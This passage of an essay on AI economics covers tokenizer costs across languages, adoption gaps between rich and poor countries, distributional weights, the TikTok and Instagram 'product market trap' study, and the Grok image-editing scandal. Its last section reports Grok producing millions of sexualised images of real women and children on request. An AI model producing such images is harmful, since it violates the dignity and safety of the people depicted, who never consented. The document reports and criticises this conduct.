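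This penalty used to be severe. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, compared translations of the same sentences and found that some languages needed up to fifteen times as many tokens as others. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, found that speakers of many languages were paying more for worse results and tended to live where the services were already least affordable.

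Developers have since removed much of this token penalty for some languages. When OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in 2024, a new tokenizer cut the company's sample sentence in Gujarati from 145 tokens to 33, and the same sentence in English from 27 to 24. The Gujarati sentence had needed more than five times as many tokens as the English one and now needed about 1.4 times as many. OpenAI showed the comparison for only twenty languages, so it is poor evidence about the smallest ones. But it shows that the penalty came from a design choice that a company could change.

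Finally, developers test low-resource languages less, and they are unlikely to fix faults they never see. One of the best-known multilingual tests, MMMLU, consists of translations of an English multiple-choice exam, MMLU, into 14 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) found in *Global MMLU* that 28 per cent of the MMLU questions they examined needed culturally specific knowledge. About 85 per cent of the questions that needed geographical knowledge concerned North America or Europe. A model could therefore do well on the Swahili version without knowing anything about land rights in Tanzania.

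A company with a commercial reason to work on all three problems can buy text, hire native speakers to write and grade answers, and commission tests. The shortage of training text therefore depends partly on what the web already contains and partly on what companies have chosen to spend money on.

### How large the quality gap is

For some languages, the gap with English has almost closed. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compiles test results for Japanese. On the MMLU exam, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, answered about 50 per cent of questions correctly in Japanese and 70 per cent in English. GPT-4o scored 80 and 89 per cent. On a harder version of the exam, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 87 per cent in Japanese and 85 per cent in English.

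Japanese is not a low-resource language, though, and its speakers are mostly well off. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages, including several African ones, so the results are directly comparable across languages, apart from any faults in translation. The models did well in high-resource languages and markedly worse in low-resource ones, with gaps of up to 24.3 per cent.

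OpenAI reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 on MMMLU in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The version that reasons at length before answering scored about 91 per cent in Spanish and 81 per cent in Yoruba. The faster version scored about 88 per cent in Spanish but only 66 per cent in Yoruba. Extra reasoning apparently makes up for some of the missing training text, but it takes more computing, so Yoruba speakers have the most to gain from the version that is more expensive to run. An average over fourteen languages would largely hide this gap, since a ten-point shortfall in one language lowers the average by less than a point.

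Those results also count against a purely commercial explanation. The reasoning version scored about 90 per cent in both Bengali and Japanese, although Bengali speakers are on average much poorer. Bengali has a large written literature and well over 200 million speakers, which seems to have been enough for the model to do well. I suspect that money matters most for languages with little text online, because somebody has to pay to create the missing text.

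### Who uses chatbots now

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means that a country's use is proportional to its working-age population. In September 2025 Anthropic put Singapore at 4.6 and Canada at 2.9, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Use per working-age person was therefore about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria.

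Anthropic found that, across countries, 1 per cent more GDP per person went with 0.7 per cent more use of Claude per person. If this held across the whole range, a country with twenty times the income would use Claude about eight times as much per person. Anthropic (2026) again concluded in its January report that GDP per person explains the differences well. Strauss (2026) reanalysed the company's data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and argued that this is not true of middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives.

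Microsoft's broader measure is the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product in a given period. The latest figures in this table come from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) and the rest from Microsoft. I calculated the last two columns. "Global North" and "Global South" roughly mean developed and developing countries.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
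|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft says the divide is widening, and in percentage points it is. But the ratio has hardly moved, and in the latest quarter use grew by a slightly larger percentage in the South. That is closer to what Anthropic found for Claude. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide* reports that Anthropic's researchers saw no sign of the gap between countries closing or widening.

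Microsoft's estimates rely mainly on Windows computers and Microsoft products, only partly capture Apple devices, and lack consolidated data for Russia, Iran and China, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* (2026) reports that Microsoft does not yet count some newer AI services, and that a wider measure in the next edition should raise China's figure in particular.

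Much of the divide in AI use comes from differences in internet access rather than chatbot design, and AI companies aren't responsible for missing infrastructure such as power lines. By Microsoft's figures, 90.1 per cent of people in the North use the internet, compared with 65.7 per cent in the South. Dividing AI use by internet use gives about 31 per cent for the North and 23 per cent for the South, which lowers the ratio between them from almost 1.8 to 1.3. National income doesn't fully explain the differences between countries. VietNamNet's *Việt Nam đứng sau một nước Đông Nam Á* (2026) puts AI use at 27.9 per cent in Vietnam, close to the average for the North, and only 13.4 per cent in Thailand, which is richer.

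Language also seems to affect how much people use AI. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds lower use in countries where low-resource languages dominate, such as Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for GDP and internet access. This isn't proof, because these countries may differ in other ways that the adjustment misses. South Korea offers better evidence. Use there rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean.

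If that interpretation is right, a company cannot learn much about the possible demand for a Hausa chatbot by counting the users of a bad one. Hausa speakers use it little because it serves them poorly, and their low use then becomes a reason not to improve it. Korean speakers escaped this cycle, but they had money to spend once the product improved.

People in poorer countries also use chatbots for different things. VietNamNet reports that the share of use devoted to homework and academic work is 32 per cent higher in developing countries than the world average. Much of the industry's recent effort has gone into improving models at coding, which firms pay well for. Students may benefit from what the firms paid for, since a better coding model may also be a better chemistry tutor. They benefit less if they need a tutor that knows their national syllabus and explains it in their own language.

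### Counting a poorer person's dollar for more

Distributional weights are meant to correct for such differences in purchasing power. The usual formula is:

weight = (reference income / person's income)^η

The reference income is often the national median, and a person who earns that amount has a weight of 1. The exponent η (eta) sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. At η = 0, every dollar counts the same. For someone with half the reference income, the weight is 2 at η = 1 and 4 at η = 2.

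The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to judging public projects, sets η at 1.3, close to what Layard and colleagues estimated in 2008 from surveys of how happiness varies with income. The US Office of Management and Budget used 1.4 in its 2023 version of Circular A-4, the guide for analysing federal regulations. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to withdraw that version and bring back the one from 2003.

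Suppose that a company can build one of two features. Feature A is worth $10 a month to each of 1 million people who earn $60,000 a year. Feature B is worth $0.50 a month to each of 5 million people who earn $3,000. Without weights, A is worth $10 million a month and B $2.5 million, so A wins by 4 to 1. With $60,000 as the reference income, A's users have a weight of 1 and B's users have a weight of 20^η:

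| η | Weighted value of A | Weighted value of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $2.5 million | A wins 4 to 1 |
| 0.5 | $10 million | $11.2 million | B wins 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 | $10 million | $50 million | B wins 5 to 1 |
| 1.3 | $10 million | $123 million | B wins 12 to 1 |
| 1.4 | $10 million | $166 million | B wins 17 to 1 |

A different reference income would multiply both columns by the same number and leave the results alone.

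Over a year, A is worth $120 to someone who earns $60,000, and B is worth $6 to someone who earns $3,000. Both amounts are 0.2 per cent of the user's income, so they count equally at η = 1. The result is 5 to 1 in B's favour because B has five times as many users.

B overtakes A once η passes about 0.46, so the example does not depend on a figure as high as 1.3. Governments use figures like 1.3 for differences within a country, and they may not hold between people whose incomes differ twentyfold and who face different prices. Lower prices in the poorer country change nothing at η = 1, since they raise the real value of the 50 cents and of the $3,000 in the same proportion.

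The company considers only the revenue it can collect. If it can charge users a fifth of what each feature is worth to them, A brings in $2 million a month and B brings in $500,000. If each feature costs $1 million a month to run, the company will build only A, even if it has engineers to spare.

### Free tiers, lower prices and open models

Companies can answer that they already serve poor people for little or no money. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* reports that almost 90 per cent of ChatGPT's users live outside the United States and Canada. CIOL's *ChatGPT Passes 900 Million Weekly Users as Paid Base Grows* (2026) reports that India alone had about 100 million weekly users early in 2026. Few products have reached so many people in poorer countries within a few years of launch.

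Free access removes price as a barrier for people with no money to spare. It also gives the company a reason to care about some of their languages. When OpenAI gives a Gujarati speaker a free answer, OpenAI pays for the computing, so a tokenizer that needs a quarter as many tokens for Gujarati saves it money.

That incentive has more to do with the cost of the answers than their quality. When advertising pays for free use, how much a company can earn from a user still depends on her spending power. The Decoder cites Pinterest, an image-sharing site that takes in $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents elsewhere. Someone who writes in Yoruba may be better off with a free chatbot than with none, but the company may still put her needs last when it decides what to improve.

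Cheaper plans help those who want more than the free version provides. OpenAI sells ChatGPT Go for about $5 a month in India, and Business Standard's *ChatGPT likely to have 220 mn paying subscribers every week by 2030* (2025) reports that the company gave a free year of the plan to Indians who signed up during a promotion that began in November 2025. Within three weeks, the app fell from fifth to eleventh among India's top-earning apps, so the offer apparently cost OpenAI some revenue there. A firm that wants profit has good reason to charge less where people can pay less, which also benefits its poorer customers. Still, $5 a month is 2 per cent of income for someone who earns $3,000 a year, while the $20 monthly plan is 0.4 per cent for someone who earns $60,000.

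Prices per token have fallen by much more than any regional discount. Stanford HAI's 2025 *AI Index* estimated that the price of a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a drop of more than 99 per cent. At such prices a clinic in Malawi could run a text service for very little, even if Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language, needed several times as many tokens as English. This is probably the strongest commercial reply. But the estimate compares models of equal quality as measured in English, and a cheap model that makes mistakes in Chichewa would still serve the clinic poorly.

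Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a university or local firm can train it further on text in its own language without asking the original developer to make that language a priority. VietNamNet reports Microsoft's view that these models lower costs and make local adaptation easier. As evidence, Microsoft cites growth in the number of applications on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and software, from 124,000 at the end of 2023 to 1.46 million in September 2026. These figures don't indicate how many people use the applications or in which languages. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing countries adapt affordable, task-specific "small AI" to local languages instead of building frontier models.

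Someone still has to pay to adapt chatbots to more languages. IT-Online's *SA holds its own as global AI adoption accelerates* (2026) describes LINGUA Africa, a collaboration between Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and the Masakhane African Languages Hub to develop datasets, models and tools for African languages. Doing this through an "AI for Good" programme is sensible, but it suggests that Microsoft did not expect ordinary sales to pay for the work.

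### Whether every dollar should count equally

In *Three Basic Postulates for Applied Welfare Economics* (1971), the economist Arnold Harberger rejected distributional weights, proposing that economists should normally add up costs and benefits without regard to who receives them. He thought economists had some skill at measuring what a dam is worth to farmers, but no special authority on whose gains should count for more. Two analysts who chose their own weights could agree on every fact about the dam and still disagree about whether to build it.

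In 1978 he raised a more damaging objection, that weights can justify enormous waste. He imagined carrying ice cream by camel from a richer oasis to a poorer one. With a large enough weight on the poorer oasis, the trip looks worthwhile even if most of the ice cream melts on the way. In the example above, at η = 1, a scheme that took $10 million from A's users and delivered $600,000 to B's users would pass the test, since 20 times $600,000 is $12 million, even though almost any other way of moving the money would be better.

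Harberger's approach leaves redistribution to taxes and transfers, and the two features show why this is attractive. Suppose the company builds A, and a government takes $2.50 a month from each of A's users and gives 50 cents to each of the people who would have used B. The second group is exactly as well off as if they had B, and each of A's users still gains $7.50. Compared with building B, nobody loses and a million people gain, so choosing B is a mistake if somebody actually makes the transfer.

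In the example, however, A's users might live in Ohio and B's users in northern Nigeria. The American government can tax the Ohio users but spends nearly all the proceeds at home, and the Nigerian government cannot tax them. Foreign aid is the closest thing to a transfer between the two groups, and in 2024 the main donor countries gave about a third of 1 per cent of their national income. A's users *could* compensate the people who go without B, but without a transfer they don't. Harberger wrote of adding up benefits within a "relevant group", and his example was a nation. Governments that use weights mostly do the same, since they write their guides to judge how policies affect their own residents. A company that claims to work for all of humanity has chosen a much larger group, and no government can tax and spend across all of it.

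The company could build A and send the proceeds to the people it passed over. If it keeps a fifth of A's value, it has $2 million a month before costs, but paying five million people 50 cents a month each would take $2.5 million, and it would need a cheap way to send the payments. It might do more good by giving larger sums to fewer of them. Either way, the argument for building A would depend on how the company spends the money, as Anthropic's defence of its own sales does.

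Harberger's objection still gives such a company a useful test, which is whether the people it wants to help would rather have the cash. If a Hausa chatbot cost $3 a month per user and was worth only 50 cents a month to each, they surely would. Software often passes this test because most of the cost is up front. Suppose it takes $6 million to make a model good in Hausa and 10 cents a month to serve each user, and five million users each get 50 cents of value a month. Together they gain $2.5 million a month for $500,000 in running costs, so the project covers its initial cost in three months with every dollar counted equally. But if the company can collect only a fifth of the value, its revenue just covers the running costs, and it never recovers the $6 million.

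## The TikTok and Instagram experiment on people who would rather a product did not exist

Adding up what a Hausa chatbot is worth to each of its five million users gives the total benefit only if one person's use doesn't affect the others. The Stanford surveys of American chatbot users have the same limitation, because the economists asked each person how much she would have to be paid to give up chatbots while everybody else kept them. A product can become so common that life gets worse for people who don't have it. Some of them then start using it to avoid that loss, and an economist who asks what it is worth to them will count avoiding the loss as a gain.

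Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, an article in the American Economic Review. They call it a *product market trap* when people choose to use a product they would prefer did not exist.

### A trap for two people

Suppose Ada and Tom are the only two students in a department when a free app appears. The table shows how much a month of each outcome is worth to them, compared with a world without the app.

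| | Ada | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Neither uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Only Ada uses it | +$10 | −$30 |
| Only Tom uses it | −$30 | +$10 |
| Both use it | −$5 | −$5 |

If only one student uses the app, that student enjoys the videos and the other misses jokes and invitations. When both use it, they also spend their evenings comparing themselves with each other. Ada is better off joining whether or not Tom does, since she gains $10 instead of nothing if he stays off and loses $5 instead of $30 if he joins. The same is true of Tom, so both join, and each ends up $5 worse off than before the app existed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

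If an economist asks Ada how much she would have to be paid to leave the app while Tom stays, she will say $25, because she loses $5 a month by staying and would lose $30 by leaving alone. Tom will say the same. The economist will report a consumer surplus of $50 a month from an app that leaves its two users $10 worse off in total.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) set this out formally in a late manuscript of the article. Let *u*(1, *X*) be a person's utility from using the product when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) her utility from abstaining. For a free product:

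individual surplus = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*)

product market surplus = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, 0)

Economists usually assume that abstainers are unaffected by how many others use a product, which makes individual surplus equal to product market surplus. If abstainers are worse off when others use it, individual surplus overstates the product's benefit to a user by the amount an abstainer loses. A user is in a trap when her individual surplus is positive and her product market surplus is negative.

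Revenue also overstates the app's benefit. Once Ada and Tom both use the app, the company can charge each of them almost $25 a month. It could not have started at that price, because the first to join would have got only $10 of value, so it does better to give the app away and charge later. It can also raise the price by making it worse to go without the app. If the student without the app lost $40 instead of $30, each would pay up to $35, even though the app was no better.

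In the policy brief *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point to features that may work this way. TikTok hides video comments from people without an account, and X blocks them from reading full threads.

### What the students chose

The economists recruited American students in the summer of 2023 through College Pulse, a company that runs online student panels. Their main samples included 371 TikTok users, 336 students who did not use TikTok, 235 Instagram users and 25 students who did not use Instagram. Another 272 students answered similar questions about map apps such as Google Maps.

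Each user first considered deactivating her account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on the platform. She accepted or refused a series of payments until her answers narrowed her price, the least she would accept, to a $20 range. The researchers would choose one student at her university and draw a payment at random, and the chosen student would get the deal only if the payment covered her price. Asking for more than she needed could therefore lose her a deal she wanted, but could not raise the payment.

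Next, she gave her price for leaving if the researchers had also offered to pay every other participating student at her university to leave. Any drop in her price would show how much of the platform's value to her depended on her peers using it.

In the last step, she chose for everybody whether to keep things as they were or deactivate the accounts of all participating students, including her own. The researchers promised to pay each of the others just enough to make up for the loss, so she would not have to worry about harming them. If she chose deactivation, they offered her money to keep the accounts open instead, so a student who turned down $40 was in effect giving up $40 to have everyone leave.

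| Over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users required to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users required if others were asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Average amount non-users would pay for everyone to leave | $65 | $39 |
| Non-users who would pay for everyone to leave | 83% | 56% |

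The averages for non-users come from the 2024 manuscript, and the other figures come from the 2026 brief, which cites the published article. The Becker Friedman Institute summarised an earlier version with slightly different results, such as $59 instead of $55 for quitting TikTok while others stay on it.

About nine in ten users required money to leave on their own, so by the usual measure TikTok and Instagram benefit their users a lot. But the average user of either platform would have paid to leave it if the other users left too.

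Subtracting the first measure from the second, as in the example, gives the loss that the average user expected from being the only one to leave: $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram. The students who abstained put their losses at $65 and $39. Their smaller losses make sense, since the people who would most mind being left out have probably joined already. The $39 figure is rough because it comes from only 25 Instagram abstainers.

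The result is much clearer for TikTok than for Instagram. More than half of Instagram users would not have paid for everyone to leave, and the median user valued the platform's existence at about $10. A minority with strong feelings against it pulled the average below zero.

The second row of the table suggests that a simple agreement to quit would not last, because users would be tempted to go back. Even with most of their peers gone, users on average still valued having an account, as Ada would if Tom deleted the app.

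The economists also asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. The most common answer was fear of missing out, which 76 per cent of the Instagram group and 40 per cent of the TikTok group gave. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction, which can keep people using a product even if nobody else does. When the economists asked the TikTok group how they would feel if they alone left, 33 per cent said they would be indifferent and 17 per cent expected to benefit. Social pressure therefore explains only part of why these users stay.

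### Students, volunteers and imaginary worlds

Students are among the heaviest users of social media, and they live close to the people whose parties they might miss. Bursztyn and colleagues accept that older adults may feel less of this social pressure and may use the platforms more for information. Also, only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part in a study that might require them to deactivate their accounts.

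Among Instagram users who agreed to take part, 57 per cent said they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, compared with 39 per cent of those who refused. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47 per cent, which is lower but still nearly half of the users the economists approached.

It is also hard to say what a world without a familiar product would be like. The researchers said they would carry out the mass deactivation only if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university, and they never reached that share at any university. They concede that their instructions, which made the deactivation sound likely, may come close to deception. Students in the Instagram and map surveys put the chance of it happening at about 45 per cent on average, so many seem to have taken the choice seriously.

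Users' answers depended on the question. Sixty per cent of TikTok users would have paid for a four-week shutdown on campus, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, 46 per cent would have paid for the shutdown and 57 per cent preferred a world without the app. These answers don't have to conflict, since someone may want a month's break from an app without wanting it abolished. But it would be unwise to quote either TikTok figure alone as the share of people who wish TikTok did not exist.

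The map apps provide a check on whether students simply liked the idea of switching things off. Students still placed a large positive value on maps when everyone would lose them, and only 5 per cent of respondents preferred a world without them. They valued maps less in the collective question than in the individual one, perhaps because some dislike large technology companies or other people's phone use. The drop was significantly larger for Instagram. The same causes may explain some of Instagram's drop, but probably not most of it.

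Bursztyn and colleagues also have a possible conflict of interest, because some of them founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to spend time away from social media together.

### Parents who buy AI and would prefer a ban

No published experiment appears to have offered chatbot users the full set of choices with money at stake. The Stanford estimate of $172 billion a year corresponds to the first row of the table, and nobody has measured the third row for AI.

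Three of the four economists, Bursztyn, Jiménez-Durán and Roth, ran the closest study, which measured parents' demand for AI. Bursztyn and colleagues asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, if 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average amount parents would pay rose by $1.83 for each increase of ten percentage points. ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), an announcement from a German research group involved in the study, puts the total increase from 20 to 80 per cent at around $11.

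A rise like this may occur because AI becomes more useful to a teenager when his friends have it, or because going without it becomes worse for him. The price alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so the economists also asked parents whether they would prefer that no student was allowed to use AI, and 44 per cent said yes.

Other parents first read about a field experiment in which students with unrestricted AI later scored nearly 20 per cent lower on a test they took without it. Of these parents, 57 per cent preferred that no student use AI, yet they would pay as much for the subscription as the parents who had not read about the experiment. In a follow-up with 200 parents, most said they would not let their child use AI if other children did not.

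This looks a lot like Ada and Tom's problem. Telling parents that more teenagers used AI had no significant effect on their view of its quality or on their support for a ban, which suggests that they didn't take other people's use as a sign that AI was good.

Still, parents answered the yes-or-no question about a ban on behalf of the people who would use the product, and no payment depended on their answer. The question was also only about students, so it doesn't tell us whether people would prefer a world without chatbots. The economists excluded about half of the would-be participants for failing a comprehension question. The study is good reason to suspect a trap in schoolwork, but we can't use it to calculate how much to subtract from the surplus.

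### Job applications, coursework and offices

A chatbot can write a persuasive cover letter in seconds, which helps the first applicant to use it. Once every applicant uses one, employers learn less from any letter. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) estimates a model of a digital labour market in which workers write applications and bid for jobs. Before chatbots, the effort in an application helped employers identify able workers. The researchers then simulated the same market, changing only the writing so that it took no effort. Employers relied more on the bids, and because more able workers tended to have higher costs, hiring shifted towards less able ones.

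Total surplus in the simulation fell by only 1 per cent, but an able worker may lose a good deal, even if she never uses a chatbot. Some less able workers gain, so it is not a trap for everyone. The researchers add that in a less crowded market, chatbots might improve matching by helping applicants show which jobs suit them.

Other evidence on hiring is mixed. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), a study of an AI tool for cover letters, cites an experiment in which older writing software helped workers get hired without making employers less satisfied. It also cites a study in which employers with AI help wrote more job posts but made no more matches. The extra posts may have been wasted effort, but they are not evidence that anyone wished the tool did not exist.

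The experiment the parents read about, on nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, is the most relevant evidence for coursework, but it measured harm to users. A version of the chatbot designed to help students solve problems, instead of supplying answers, had little or no bad effect on later learning. A student who avoids chatbots may still lose out if her teacher compares her essay with essays a chatbot polished. That loss is easy to imagine, and larger where grades depend on rank, but the experiment did not test for it. If the loss is real, a school could reduce it without a ban by giving every student the safer version.

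At work, much of the pressure comes from employers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024 and found that most employers encouraged chatbot use, which increased take-up. But workers whose employers encouraged chatbots also tended to benefit more from using them at work, and the finding does not show that workers would rather the tools did not exist.

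Widespread use might also harm people by making the models worse. Baumann and Akçay (2026) model this in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*. When developers train new models on text generated by older ones, the new models can lose accuracy and variety. Each person may gain by using AI while the group ends up worse off. This result is theoretical, and the size of the harm depends on how much AI-generated material gets back into training.

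### What a chatbot is worth to someone alone

An obvious objection to comparing chatbots with TikTok is that a chatbot, unlike a social network, doesn't need other users to be useful. A man who asks ChatGPT why his boiler keeps cutting out gets the same help whether or not his neighbours use it, and he loses nothing if they do. For this kind of use, chatbots resemble maps, and the ordinary surplus estimate should be about right.

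But a product can be useful to someone who is its only user and still be a trap. Ada's app was worth $10 to her when nobody else used it, and TikTok users still wanted $39 to leave when their peers were leaving too. Whether a product is a trap for her depends on whether other people's use makes her worse off. That may happen when she is competing for a job, a university place or a promotion, and the same subscription covers those uses as well as help with the boiler.

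The Stanford surveys can't separate them, because respondents gave a single value for all AI tools. Researchers could separate them by asking the members of a school year or an office for two prices, one to give up chatbots on their own and one to give them up along with the rest of the group. The American experiment in which ChatGPT users were paid to stop for two weeks has already shown that a browser extension can block the main services. A school or an employer could recruit a whole group much more easily than the TikTok researchers could recruit two-thirds of a university.

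Until someone runs that experiment, a company cannot assume that rising demand for a homework tool means families are better off with it. The company may also have an incentive to tell parents how many of their children's classmates already have a subscription. Parents in the existing experiment would pay about $11 more when most other teenagers had AI, so telling them this could sell more subscriptions.

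## Grok's image editing and the people in the pictures

A student who stays off TikTok can join if being left out becomes too hard, but some products harm people who could not escape the harm by joining. In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, makes Grok and owns X. Users got the pictures they asked for, and the company got their attention and sometimes their subscriptions. The people in the photographs were not part of this exchange, and subscribing would not have protected them.

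### Counting the pictures

Users of X could reply to a photograph of a woman by asking Grok's account to undress her, and the account would post the result publicly. Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days.

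The journalists and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit organisation that studies online abuse, made separate estimates of how many were sexual:

| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What they counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men and children |
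| Share of all images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The journalists used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center's sample contained 12,995 sexualised images. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimates a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

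The Center's definition matters more than its sampling. It counted pictures of anyone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's picture of himself would count. Neither count separates people who had consented from people who had not, so the number of pictures made against somebody's wishes must be lower than 3 million, though nobody knows by how much. TechSpot reports that Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, estimated that 85 per cent of Grok's images were sexualised, a higher share than either team found.

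Even the lower count is very high. Conger and colleagues compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. One was made from a selfie that a child had taken before school. Some images could still be reached at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts.

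### From a paywall to a ban

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that in early January Grok's account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". X's statement put responsibility on users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

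On 8 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to create images through Grok's account. Futurism, which dates the change to 9 January, points out that subscribers could still use it to undress people in pictures, and that Grok's website still allowed this for free. About a week later X announced that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the app and website still made sexual images in private.

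Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January and restored access within about a month. LexisNexis' *Elon Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* reports bans in several countries. Bloomberg Government's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the tool kept operating in the United States with limited government intervention.

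Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January. It can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). In October, Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had broken its duties. Before finding a breach, it must send X a provisional view and let the company respond. The investigation covers only X, because gaps in the Online Safety Act prevented Ofcom from investigating images made in the standalone Grok service.

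The European Commission opened its own case in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The case was still pending in December. None of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). Ireland's data protection regulator has also opened a formal inquiry, according to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*.

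Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit and intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A general image editor remains legal if its provider builds in adequate safeguards. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, and individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule as much as it needed to enforce its existing ones.

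### A feature that earns money and does harm

Grok was directly aligned with these users, in Korinek and Balwit's sense, because it did what they asked. The harm was an externality, and neither revenue nor consumer surplus includes it.

Suppose that 1,000 people would like an image-editing feature. Of these, 900 want to improve their holiday photographs, and 300 of them value the feature at $15 a month and 600 at $5. The other 100 want to undress women they know, at a rate of one picture a month each. Half of this group values the feature at $20 a month and half at $5. Suppose also that each woman would want at least $500 to put up with the picture. Leaving running costs aside, the monthly totals are:

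| Version of the feature | Revenue | Consumer surplus | Harm to the women | Net total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no safeguards | $0 | $8,750 | $50,000 | −$41,250 |
| $8, no safeguards | $2,800 | $2,700 | $25,000 | −$19,500 |
| $8, no undressing | $2,400 | $2,100 | $0 | $4,500 |
| Free, no undressing | $0 | $7,500 | $0 | $7,500 |

Compared with having no feature, the $8 version without safeguards brings in $2,800 and gives its users $2,700 of surplus, but leaves people as a whole $19,500 worse off. A user survey like the Stanford one would record the $2,700 as a benefit, including $600 that comes from undressing women. The figure of $500 in harm per picture is invented, but this version leaves people worse off overall if the harm is anything above $110 per picture.

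A stronger objection is that nobody should put such a harm in dollars at all. Some women would refuse any sum. And if the men in the example were rich enough to value each picture at $1,000, making the pictures would increase total surplus. It would still be wrong, but the calculation doesn't show this because it counts the pleasure of humiliating someone as a benefit like any other. The example shows that a profitable and popular feature can fail the economist's test, but a feature that passed could still be unacceptable.

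Many people used Grok harmlessly. By the Center's figures, about 1.6 million of the images in those eleven days were not sexual, and the last two rows of the table preserve the value of such pictures. Safeguards have some drawbacks, since Grok may now refuse to edit a swimwear shop's catalogue.

### Why the paywall did not price the harm

X's change of 8 January resembles the move from the table's first row to its second. Conger and colleagues report that the change greatly reduced the number of images. In the example, half of the men who want to undress women leave because of the price, but so do two-thirds of the people with holiday photographs.

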